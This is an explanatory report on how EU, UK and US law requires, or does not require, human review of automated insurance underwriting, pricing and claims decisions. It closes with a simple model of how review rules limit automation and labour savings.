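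Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs, normally for at least six months. An insurer that builds its own underwriting model is both provider and deployer. EIOPA lists further duties, including assessing the effects on fundamental rights before first use and taking corrective action after a serious incident.

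Article 14 requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, which lets a person intervene, but makes optional what they call a gate, where a person approves each decision before it takes effect. A life insurer could let software issue every policy immediately while a trained underwriter watches the results and steps in when something looks odd. The insurer could comply even if she overrode nothing all year, as long as she was able to, although a supervisor might question whether she was overseeing anything.

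In practice, an underwriter can reverse the software's refusals more easily than its approvals. If the software refuses an applicant, she can reopen the file and make an offer. If it sells a policy far too cheaply to someone with a serious heart condition, the insurer may have to honour it, because an insurer can't usually cancel a contract just because its own software misjudged an honest applicant. A short delay before policies take effect would let her reverse both kinds of decision, but the AI Act doesn't require one.

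An insurer that complies with Article 14 of the AI Act may still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, because the underwriter who monitors the results hasn't considered the teacher's case. The insurer therefore still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and must offer her human review if she asks. The AI Act also gives her the right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harms her. That explanation makes it much easier for her to ask for a review.

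These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date Barczentewicz reports from May's political agreement. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and it has been in force since July. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly, so a life insurer with a stable older model might have longer to comply.

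### Motor, home and other insurance

Insurance law already applies to AI, whatever its class under the AI Act, and EIOPA expects national supervisors to enforce it. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management explains how the law applies to systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as software that prices motor policies or sorts home insurance claims. The opinion interprets existing duties and creates no new ones. Those duties come mainly from Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' capital and risk management, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs how insurers sell.

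EIOPA wants insurers to assess the risk of each use and then choose controls to match. Relevant factors include the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data and how autonomously the system acts. The controls include human oversight, record-keeping, data governance and explainability. The insurer's board stays responsible for the whole arrangement, and staff need training for their part in it. A model that suggests which home insurance claims to inspect first therefore needs lighter oversight than one that rejects claims without further checks.

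The opinion doesn't set a point at which an underwriter must approve individual decisions. A motor insurer could let software price and issue every policy and satisfy the opinion, as long as someone competent supervised the system as a whole. This flexibility suits an industry with many uses of AI, but it makes compliance harder to judge from outside, because two regulators could reasonably disagree about whether the same claims software has enough oversight.

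Article 22 of the GDPR also applies to these products. Refusing a young driver compulsory motor insurance could stop her from driving to work, which is at least as serious as some of the decisions the AI Act treats as high-risk. A motor insurer can therefore fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act but still need a legal ground under the GDPR for its automated refusals.

### Britain's general permission

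The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A firm may now make significant decisions by software alone unless a specific restriction applies. It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent, but it still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using personal data.

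Article 22A defines the decisions covered as those that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are solely automated, meaning that they involve no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B contains the restrictions. Article 22C requires the firm to give people information about such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government adjust the regime by regulation, for instance by specifying cases that do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement.

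A motor insurer that prices by age, car, postcode and claims history can probably rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis, which requires it to weigh its purpose against the effect on the customer. It can't use the newer basis of "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes and requires no such weighing. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists this among the restrictions on automated decision-making.

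Health data get stricter treatment. If an automated decision rests even partly on special category data, the ICO says, one of these conditions has to hold:

- The applicant has explicitly agreed, and the insurer relies on that consent alone.
- A contract with the applicant makes the decision necessary, and the insurer also meets a "substantial public interest" condition.
- A law demands or permits the decision, and the insurer again meets a condition of that kind.

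This makes automating life underwriting difficult but not impossible. The Data Protection Act 2018 contains a substantial public interest condition for insurance, which can cover health data that an insurer needs for underwriting. The teacher's insurer could combine it with the contract condition, but would then have to explain why an automated decision is necessary for the contract when an underwriter could make one. Life insurers in Britain therefore still have to make the same necessity argument as under European law, which motor insurers there mostly no longer have to make.

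Relying on consent avoids the argument but again raises the question of whether the applicant had a genuine choice. An insurer could also give every case that uses health data to an underwriter, so that the decision isn't solely automated and the restriction doesn't apply. Or it could sell a policy that doesn't need the data. Some British life policies for people over 50 accept everyone in the age range without medical questions. The insurer compensates for the missing information, typically by paying out less for the same premium and setting a waiting period before full cover starts.

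The rules for an automated travel insurance quote depend more on the type of data used than on the product's name. An insurer can price lost luggage cover from the destination and dates. If it also asks about heart conditions, the automated quote may fall under the health data rules, provided its effect is significant enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

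The ICO's draft gives criteria for human reviewers, such as an underwriter who reviews decisions made by an insurer's software. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome, and she needs the discretion and authority to change the decision. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and she should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

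These requirements apply to every decision the firm makes about a person. The ICO explains that spot checks aren't sufficient because some decisions are never checked. Random holdouts and post-issue audits, which life insurers use to check accelerated underwriting, therefore don't make the unchecked policies any less automated. They may be excellent ways of finding errors in the program, and an insurer might learn more from them than from an underwriter who glances at every file, but the legal test applies to each applicant's decision rather than to the system as a whole.

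The human must also be involved before the firm applies the decision and while they can still change it. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count. The ICO describes a bank whose algorithm decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, where a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. That arrangement lacks meaningful human involvement. Review on request is a safeguard that the law attaches to automated decisions, so offering it doesn't make those decisions human ones.

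In another of the regulator's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This counts as human review, even though the system collected the evidence and picked out the employee. An underwriter can likewise use software that gathers the records and proposes a price, provided the decision is really hers.

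Suppose the underwriter who receives the teacher's file sees a proposed risk class and two buttons, "accept" and "reject". If "reject" only sends the file back to the same model, she has no authority over the outcome. If she sees the class but not the prescription record behind it, she can't take the relevant data into account. If she has both the record and the authority but must review 200 files an hour, the review may meet the requirements on paper but not in practice. The draft sets no minimum review time, but it tells firms to keep a record of how the human was involved, and a regulator could check those records for implausibly fast decisions, such as ones made in four seconds. Whether reviewers in better conditions catch mistakes is an empirical question.

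A complicated model makes the test harder to pass. Firms must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis that evaluates or predicts things about a person. The ICO is concerned that reviewers find complex profiles difficult to explain or challenge. An underwriter can easily check a fixed table that adds 20 percent for smokers, but may be unable to say what would change the result when a model calculates a score from hundreds of variables.

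Some automated outcomes are too simple to count as decisions by the system. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects the others only applies a human's rule, according to the ICO. An insurer that covers nobody over 80 could make the same argument about its age limit. It couldn't make that argument about a model that weighs medical history, occupation and past claims, because the model evaluates the person. Long rule books are harder to classify, because a human wrote each rule but nobody foresaw every combination.

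The guidance includes the "evaluation, provision or denial of insurance" among the matters that can make a decision significant, so accepting an applicant can qualify as well as refusing one. A firm that can't confidently tell which people will be significantly affected should apply the safeguards to all of its decisions. An insurer that told only refused applicants how to reach a human would be taking a risk, since someone accepted at a high premium might have just as much to contest.

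The ICO published the draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and in June still presented it as a consultation text, so it could still change. The introduction to the guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), states that the previous version will remain available until the update is final and that the new text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The core of the test is unlikely to disappear, because the phrase "meaningful human involvement" is in the statute. The details, such as the advice on spot checks, are the regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree with them.

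Article 22 of the EU's GDPR contains no such phrase, but EU regulators apply a similar standard. Under their 2018 guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An insurer that operates in Dublin and London could reasonably design one review process for both. It would need that process more in Dublin, where even a motor insurer must qualify for one of the exceptions before it can omit human review.

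### The rules by type of review

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Insurance decisions covered | Prior review | Monitoring | Review on request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals, for any product | Needed if no exception applies | Doesn't replace an exception | Required if the insurer relies on contract or consent | In force; amendments under negotiation |
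| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance | Not required | Required, with the power to override | Not required; a separate right to an explanation | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 | AI that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk | No general requirement | Oversight in proportion to risk | No general right to individual review | Interprets law already in force |
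| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, without special category data | Significant decisions, such as many motor and home policies | Not required | Not required | Required for solely automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, with health data | Significant decisions, such as most life underwriting | Needed if no health data condition applies | Doesn't replace a condition | Required for solely automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |

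## What American insurance rules require of human review

American insurers face nothing like Article 22 when they decide whether to sell someone a life or motor policy, so they don't need a special legal ground to decide without a human underwriter. The American rules that reserve decisions for a human are mostly about health insurance, and they apply when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

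States make most of these rules because the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, leaves insurance regulation mainly to them. Each state has its own regulator, which licenses insurers and examines their conduct. The regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), drafts model rules, but these have no force in a state until that state adopts them.

### Governance and testing

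The most widely adopted text is NAIC (2023), a model bulletin on AI. It directs insurers to keep a written program for governing any AI system that makes or supports regulated decisions, from marketing to claims. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own texts.

The bulletin explains how existing laws on unfair trade practices apply when software makes the decision, but it creates no new law. Those laws already prohibit decisions that are "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools the insurer uses. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, called the document "an interpretive bulletin", as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*.

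Under the bulletin, an insurer should match its controls to the risk its AI poses to consumers, considering five factors. One is "the extent to which humans are involved in the final decision-making process". The others are the nature of the decision, the possible harm, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on outside suppliers. An insurer whose underwriters decide every case could therefore argue for lighter testing than one whose software issues policies on its own. That argument is weak if the underwriters approve whatever they see, but the bulletin, unlike British law, has no test of meaningful involvement.

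The bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms the consumer and violates insurance standards. A lawful refusal doesn't meet that definition, so the duty to reduce the risk of such outcomes doesn't require insurers to review refusals.

Some states require more. Connecticut's version of the bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024), requires insurers based in the state to certify their compliance every year. The state's newest proposal would add ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026). Insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, which Baum and Laux would class as switches.

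In Colorado, the Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) is binding on insurers that use "external consumer data" or models that run on it. Such data includes credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits and court records. These insurers must set up a framework to detect and correct unfair discrimination by race. A board or board committee must oversee the framework, staff must keep an inventory of every model and watch for declining performance, and an officer must sign a yearly report. The rule covered only life insurers until October 2025, when the state extended it to private motor and health insurers.

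Suppose the teacher from the earlier example applied in Colorado. An insurer that priced her policy from her blood pressure and smoking history alone would probably have little to do under this regulation beyond filing a yearly statement that it uses no external consumer data. If it added her credit score, the whole framework would apply. The regulation would not require an underwriter to look at her file in either case.

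The regulation also refers to quantitative tests for discrimination that the division must define. Two years after the original rule, Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (September 2025) still advised insurers to watch for forthcoming guidance on testing.

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, covers underwriting and pricing. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), insurers must document a three-step assessment. The insurer checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, whether it has a legitimate explanation for the effect, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The letter is formally guidance, but Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reads it as a signal of the regulator's enforcement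 priorities, so an insurer would be unwise to treat it as optional.

The people who carry out these assessments study a model's results across many applicants, so an insurer can pass all three of New York's steps and still issue or refuse every policy automatically.

### Denials that need a clinician

Health insurers use "utilization review" to decide whether the care a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, determinations of medical necessity must be "made only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" (Cole, Fier and Marzen, *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, 2026). The act applies when an insurer denies, delays or modifies care on grounds of medical necessity.

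When a doctor requests a knee scan, software can collect the patient's records and compare them with clinical guidelines. If the request fits the guidelines, the insurer can generally approve it without a clinician's review. If it doesn't, a clinician must decide whether to deny it.

Texas uses broader language. Its 2025 law, SB 815, prohibits an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though insurers may still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. The meaning of "partly" is unclear. If software marks the knee scan as failing the guidelines and a physician agrees, the software has arguably made part of the decision, though one could also say the physician made all of it if she reached her own conclusion. On the stricter reading, software could contribute almost nothing to the substance of a denial. The state's insurance commissioner can audit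 how health insurers use AI in these reviews, so the commissioner's interpretation will matter a lot.

A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have been easier to satisfy. According to Cole and colleagues, it would have barred insurers from relying *solely* on AI to deny care and required a clinician with the authority to reverse each AI-assisted denial to review it. Software could therefore have recommended a denial.

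Colorado's insurance regulation also has a clause of this kind, but only for health insurers. When external consumer data or models that use it inform a decision to deny or modify a request for care, a provider (in effect, a clinician) must be "ultimately responsible for the decisions made". A medical director can be responsible for thousands of denials she never opened, so a regulator who wanted to prevent that would have to read the clause strictly. The clause also doesn't cover models that use only medical records, because the regulation's definition of external data for health insurers excludes those records.

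These texts give little detail about what the clinician must do. A New York bill from 2025, Assembly Bill 1456, is the most specific. If an insurer used algorithms in its review, a clinical reviewer would have to document that they had examined the individual patient's records before the insurer issued a denial. Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 would prohibit algorithms from superseding the reviewing clinician's decision, with penalties of $5,000 per violation and up to $500,000 a year. Connecticut legislators considered a complete ban on AI denials, but the bill did not get out of committee.

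In July 2026, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026) described state legislatures moving from broad AI governance to rules for coverage decisions. In September, Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

Federal law also requires health professionals to take part in some coverage decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public health program for older and disabled people, a physician or other suitable professional must review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. In employer health plans, if someone appeals a denial based on medical judgment, whoever decides the appeal must consult a health professional.

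State laws can't cover every health plan, because ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employers' plans. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. California's clinician rule generally can't apply to these self-insured plans. But ERISA preserves state laws that regulate insurance, so if an employer buys a policy from an insurer, the state can still regulate that insurer. Cole and colleagues therefore go too far when they extend the limit on California's rule to employer-sponsored group plans in general.

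ERISA's own requirements for employers that use AI are unsettled. Those who run a plan must act with the care of a prudent person. Cole and colleagues note that it may be imprudent to ignore tools that detect fraud, and arguably also to let such tools decide coverage alone.

The state clinician laws don't apply to motor or home insurance claims. General laws on claims handling require these insurers to investigate properly and treat claimants fairly, but these laws mostly regulate how the insurer behaves and let it choose who decides claims.

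### Notice, correction and appeal

When software turns someone down, that person may have a right to learn why, to correct the data, or to ask for human review. American law provides the first two rights fairly broadly.

The main federal rule is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers many decisions besides credit, including insurance. In insurance, "adverse action" includes refusing or cancelling cover, charging more, or offering worse terms. If an insurer does any of these even partly because of a consumer report, it must notify the person, identify the agency that supplied the report, and explain the person's right to a free copy and to dispute errors. These agencies include the Medical Information Bureau and companies that sell prescription histories.

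The act also covers some approvals. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the first price an insurer charges a customer can be an adverse action if she would have paid less had the insurer ignored her report. So if the teacher gets an instant policy in a more expensive class because her report lists someone else's insulin, the insurer may have to send her a notice even though it accepted her.

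She can then dispute the pharmacy record with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. But the act does not require the insurer to reopen her application or have an underwriter review it. Some states, including California, also entitle applicants to the reasons for an adverse underwriting decision and let them seek corrections to the insurer's own file.

Newer AI rules add to these notices without changing them much. Under the NAIC bulletin, an insurer's program should include telling affected consumers that AI is in use. New York's letter sets the same expectation for underwriting and pricing. Colorado's insurance regulation is more useful to the applicant because it requires the insurer to give her the "information necessary to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. Cole and colleagues complain that the bulletin encourages transparency but provides little direction.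 They suggest standard wording for notices and a clear description of what happens after an AI system makes an adverse decision, though only as guidance.

California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must notify people beforehand and let them opt out, or in some cases offer an appeal to a human instead. Early drafts listed insurance among the significant decisions, but the final text doesn't, so the rules don't entitle Californians to a human underwriter when software rejects their application for life insurance.

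Colorado's general AI law, SB 26-189, applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, and Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists insurance among the areas covered. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broad 2024 act that placed a duty of care on companies using "high-risk" systems. The state had postponed that act, and it never took effect. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops many of the old procedural duties, including impact assessments.

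People who receive an adverse outcome would get an explanation, a chance to correct their data, and "meaningful human review", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A person would review the decision only on request, so software could still refuse the teacher first.

How much this adds for insurance customers depends on the exemptions. The 2024 act treated insurers that followed the state's insurance-specific rules as compliant. If the replacement does the same, a refused applicant may get only the "meaningful action" information and no new right to a human. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

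Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, patients whose health plan rejects an internal appeal on medical grounds can usually take the case to independent reviewers outside the insurer.

### The supposed duty to have an underwriter

It is common to hear that regulators require a human in underwriting. The operative words of the rules don't support this.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Words on human involvement, or the nearest equivalent | Must a human decide first? |
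|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Underwriting, pricing, claims and others | "the extent to which humans are involved in the final decision-making process" | No; this is a factor in choosing controls |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1, life and motor | Any insurance practice that uses external consumer data | "overseen by the board of directors or a committee of the board" | No; the board oversees the framework |
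| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1, health | Denied or modified requests for care, if external consumer data informs them | "ultimately responsible for the decisions made" | Perhaps, depending on how the regulator reads "responsible" |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | Underwriting and pricing | Data and models must not be "based in any way on" a protected class | No |
| Connecticut's proposal | Underwriting and claims | Mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions | No; a power to stop the system is enough |
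| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions, including insurance | "meaningful human review" | No; review follows an adverse outcome |
| California SB 1120 | Medical-necessity denials, delays and modifications | "made only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" | Yes |
| Texas SB 815 | Adverse determinations in health insurance | Software may not make them "wholly or partly" | Yes |

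The belief probably comes from insurers' own practice. In the programs that presenters described to the NAIC working group in 2021, underwriters reviewed adverse decisions, and it's easy to mistake a common practice for a regulatory requirement. The bulletin also gives insurers a reason to keep the practice, since human involvement counts when they justify their controls. An insurer that tells a customer the law requires an underwriter's signature on her life policy is most likely describing a company rule.

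Patients get human review and insurance applicants don't, partly because the clinician's role is older than the software. California already allowed only qualified clinicians to deny care on medical grounds, and SB 1120 made clear that an algorithm could not take their place. Underwriting has no equivalent tradition. Underwriters are not licensed the way doctors are, so a legislature that wanted to reserve decisions for them would first have to define who counts as an underwriter.

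Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has barred health insurers in the individual and small-group markets from refusing people or charging them more because of their medical history. Insurers in those markets have largely stopped judging individual applicants, but they still decide whether to pay for particular treatments. A patient may get sicker while waiting for that decision, whereas someone refused life insurance can usually apply elsewhere, though the earlier refusal may count against them.

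### Flexible rules or mandatory review

The trade bodies for life, health and property insurers commented on the draft of the NAIC's bulletin, as did the Center for Economic Justice and other consumer representatives. A separate document, NAIC (2023), collects their comments.

Insurers prefer rules that scale with risk, because a model that picks which customers get a leaflet needs less supervision than one that refuses cover. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*, Susan Halpin, who speaks for Connecticut's health plans, argued that AI can help with claims by "improving accuracy and efficiency". Doctors partly agree. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey cited by Cole and colleagues, 57 percent of physicians said that AI automation can reduce administrative burdens. A rule that sends every case to a clinician would use up some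 of the time saved, mostly on confirming approvals that nobody disputes.

The consumer side focuses on the individual applicant. A governance program produces documents for the insurer and its regulator that applicants never see. A discrimination test can show that a model treats groups alike even when it misprices one teacher's policy because of a wrong pharmacy record. A person who checks the file before the decision takes effect might catch the error, even if the teacher never would.

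Two lawsuits that Cole and colleagues mention show how differently these remedies work. Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that its algorithmic tools led to statistically significant racial disparities in how it processed claims. A statistical test could detect such a disparity, but an adjuster looking at one damaged roof could not. The suit against Cigna followed a report that an algorithm rejected health claims without a physician's review, a complaint that testing the algorithm for racial bias would not have addressed.

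The advocates therefore have the better argument on denials of care, where a mistake can do harm before any appeal succeeds. On pricing, the insurers' preference for supervising the whole system is easier to defend, provided the supervision includes real tests. Colorado's long wait for its testing guidance is a reason to doubt that it will.

Enforcement is another weakness. Cole and colleagues found no enacted state AI law that expressly lets a patient or consumer sue an insurer for improper use of AI. The Rhode Island and Pennsylvania bills would have allowed such lawsuits. Without that right, consumers depend on a regulator to notice that an insurer has skipped a required review, unless an older law gives them a claim.

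### Federal pressure on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at a single national standard for AI. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state AI laws it considers "onerous". The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI, but not those on insurance. The NAIC responded with "deep concern" and warned of "damaging uncertainty".

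An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled and that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Even if Congress does act, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act a federal statute doesn't override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A federal AI statute that never mentioned insurance might therefore override Colorado's general AI act but not its insurance regulation.

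Pressure has had some effect even without any such statute. Goodwin lists the administration's efforts to override state laws among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its 2024 act. After a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce the original version over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

Insurance regulators have been less deterred by the order. Connecticut's testing proposal came almost a year after it. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

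## How a review requirement limits the share of decisions automated

If the law lets only humans refuse applications, and an insurer refuses a tenth of them, software can decide at most nine tenths. The insurer will usually automate fewer, because the software can't approve every acceptable application without a human. A short formula separates the law's effect from the software's.

### An invented insurer

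Sort the cases into classes by outcome, such as standard acceptances and declines. For each class, let

- s be its share of all cases;
- c be the share of the class that the system can settle to the firm's standard;
- m be 1 if a human must decide the cases in the class, and 0 if not.

Then, adding up over all classes:

automation rate = sum of s × c × (1 − m)

legal ceiling = sum of s × (1 − m)

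The legal ceiling leaves out c because it assumes a system that can handle everything.

Suppose a life insurer receives 10,000 applications a year. It accepts 70 percent at the standard price, accepts 20 percent on worse terms and declines 10 percent. Its software can settle 90 percent of the standard acceptances, 50 percent of those on worse terms and 60 percent of the declines. With no rule on human review, the software settles 6,300 + 1,000 + 600 = 7,900 applications, an automation rate of 79 percent.

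An underwriter takes 30 minutes to handle an application by hand, but only 6 minutes to review one that the software could have settled alone. If r is the review time and h the time by hand, then:

labour saving = sum of s × c × (1 − m × r ÷ h)

By hand, all 10,000 applications would take 5,000 hours.

| Who must decide | Legal ceiling | Automation rate | Underwriters' hours | Labour saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
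| No rule | 100% | 79% | 1,050 | 79% |
| Humans decide declines | 90% | 73% | 1,110 | 78% |
| Humans decide all adverse cases | 70% | 63% | 1,210 | 76% |
| Humans decide everything | 0% | 0% | 1,840 | 63% |

If a rule requires a human to make every decision, the automation rate falls from 79 percent to zero, but the insurer still saves 63 percent of its underwriters' time. The insurer could truthfully report both that AI had removed most of the underwriting work and that an underwriter had approved every policy.

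These savings depend heavily on a review taking 6 minutes. If a proper review took 15 minutes, the labour saving would drop to about 40 percent under the broadest rule but would still be 76 percent under the rule on declines. The insurer therefore gains more from hurrying its reviewers when the rule is broader.

The formula also leaves out a practical difficulty. Whether a human must decide depends on the outcome, which nobody knows until the software proposes one. If the software wrongly proposes to accept someone whom an underwriter would have declined, a rule on declines never sends the case to the underwriter. An insurer could also keep a decision automated by having its software quote an absurdly high price instead of declining. Extending the rule to all adverse cases would prevent this use of pricing. It reduces the share of decisions automated by ten percentage points but adds only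 100 hours of work.

### When people have to ask

Review on request barely changes the automation rate. Suppose no rule requires prior review, the software makes 1,600 adverse decisions, and 5 percent of the people affected, or 80 people, ask for a human to review theirs. Under a strict count, the automation rate is still 79 percent, because the decisions took effect before anyone asked for review. If the insurer subtracts the cases that a human later decides again, the rate is 78.2 percent.

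The 5 percent appeal rate is an assumption, and real rates vary a lot. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests for advance approval of care. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that people appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in plans that individuals buy on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. These appeals concern treatment and bills, so they are only a rough guide to underwriting. The invented insurer's automation rate would be 77.2 percent with an appeal rate of 11.5 percent, and 78.8 percent with an appeal rate of 1 percent.

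Review on request also takes less time than reviewing every adverse decision in advance. Even if each reconsideration takes the full 30 minutes, 80 of them take 40 hours, compared with 160 hours for advance review of all 1,600 adverse decisions. The two would take the same time only if one in five people with adverse decisions asked for review. But the people who ask aren't necessarily the ones whose decisions were wrong.

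### Faster software, same review

When an underwriter has to review every case, the review time limits how much time better software can save. Suppose the insurer's software could prepare all 10,000 applications instantly and perfectly. Each would still need 6 minutes of review, compared with 30 minutes of work by hand, so the underwriters could process applications at most five times as fast (30 ÷ 6), saving 80 percent of their time.

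This is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967. It concerns programs in which extra processors speed up only some of the work. If that work takes a share f of the original time and becomes k times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

The speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − f), however large k becomes. For the insurer, f is 24 of the 30 minutes, or 0.8, so the limit is five. Its actual speedup is only 2.7 because underwriters still handle 2,100 difficult applications from scratch.

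The limit on overall speedup is far lower if the software speeds up only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to hardware design, gives an example in which producing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the same reasoning to people who check AI output. The speedup can't exceed the time the task takes unaided divided by the time the person spends giving instructions, waiting and checking. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. The GDPval paper estimates a speedup of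 between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the expert also redoes the failures. A newer model would fail less often, but that wouldn't raise the 3.6 limit unless experts also reviewed faster.

Reviewers might check a system less as it becomes more reliable, and they can reasonably do so. In Lijo's model, a worker weighs time spent checking against time lost to mistakes, and checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, cutting the error rate tenfold saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per task, whether the rate falls from 50 percent to 5 or from 10 percent to 1. Checking eventually stops being worthwhile, at an error rate of about 0.85 percent in Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours and a detected one takes ten minutes to fix.

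A legal duty to review still applies once the software is so reliable that checks cost the insurer more than the mistakes they prevent, at least by its own accounting. The insurer will then be tempted to reduce the review to a signature. But its accounting may leave out the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant, which is one argument for the duty.

Saving staff labour does not necessarily shorten the applicant's wait. If the underwriter opens the file on Thursday, the applicant waits just as long whether the software finished it on Monday or Wednesday. Faster preparation can even lengthen the wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI speeds up the first draft, but some errors get past the reviewer and return later as correction work that takes up the same staff's time.

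### How sure the software has to be

The value of c depends partly on the firm's own standard. Many systems attach a confidence score to each proposed decision. If the score reaches a threshold, the decision takes effect, and if it doesn't, the case goes to a person. *GLiDE* (2026), which traces this policy to work by Chow in 1970, gives the two quantities that matter:

coverage = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

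selective risk = wrong decisions at or above the threshold ÷ all decisions at or above it

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk. For a given class of cases, c is the highest coverage at which the risk stays within the firm's limit.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how steeply the share of answers a system can accept automatically falls as the required accuracy rises. They used a small language model that correctly answered 81 percent of a set of questions, nearly all about short passages of text. They then trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. When the accepted answers had to be 90 percent accurate, the system could accept 85.5 percent of all answers. At 95 percent accuracy it could accept 62.1 percent, and at 97 percent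 only 38.2 percent.

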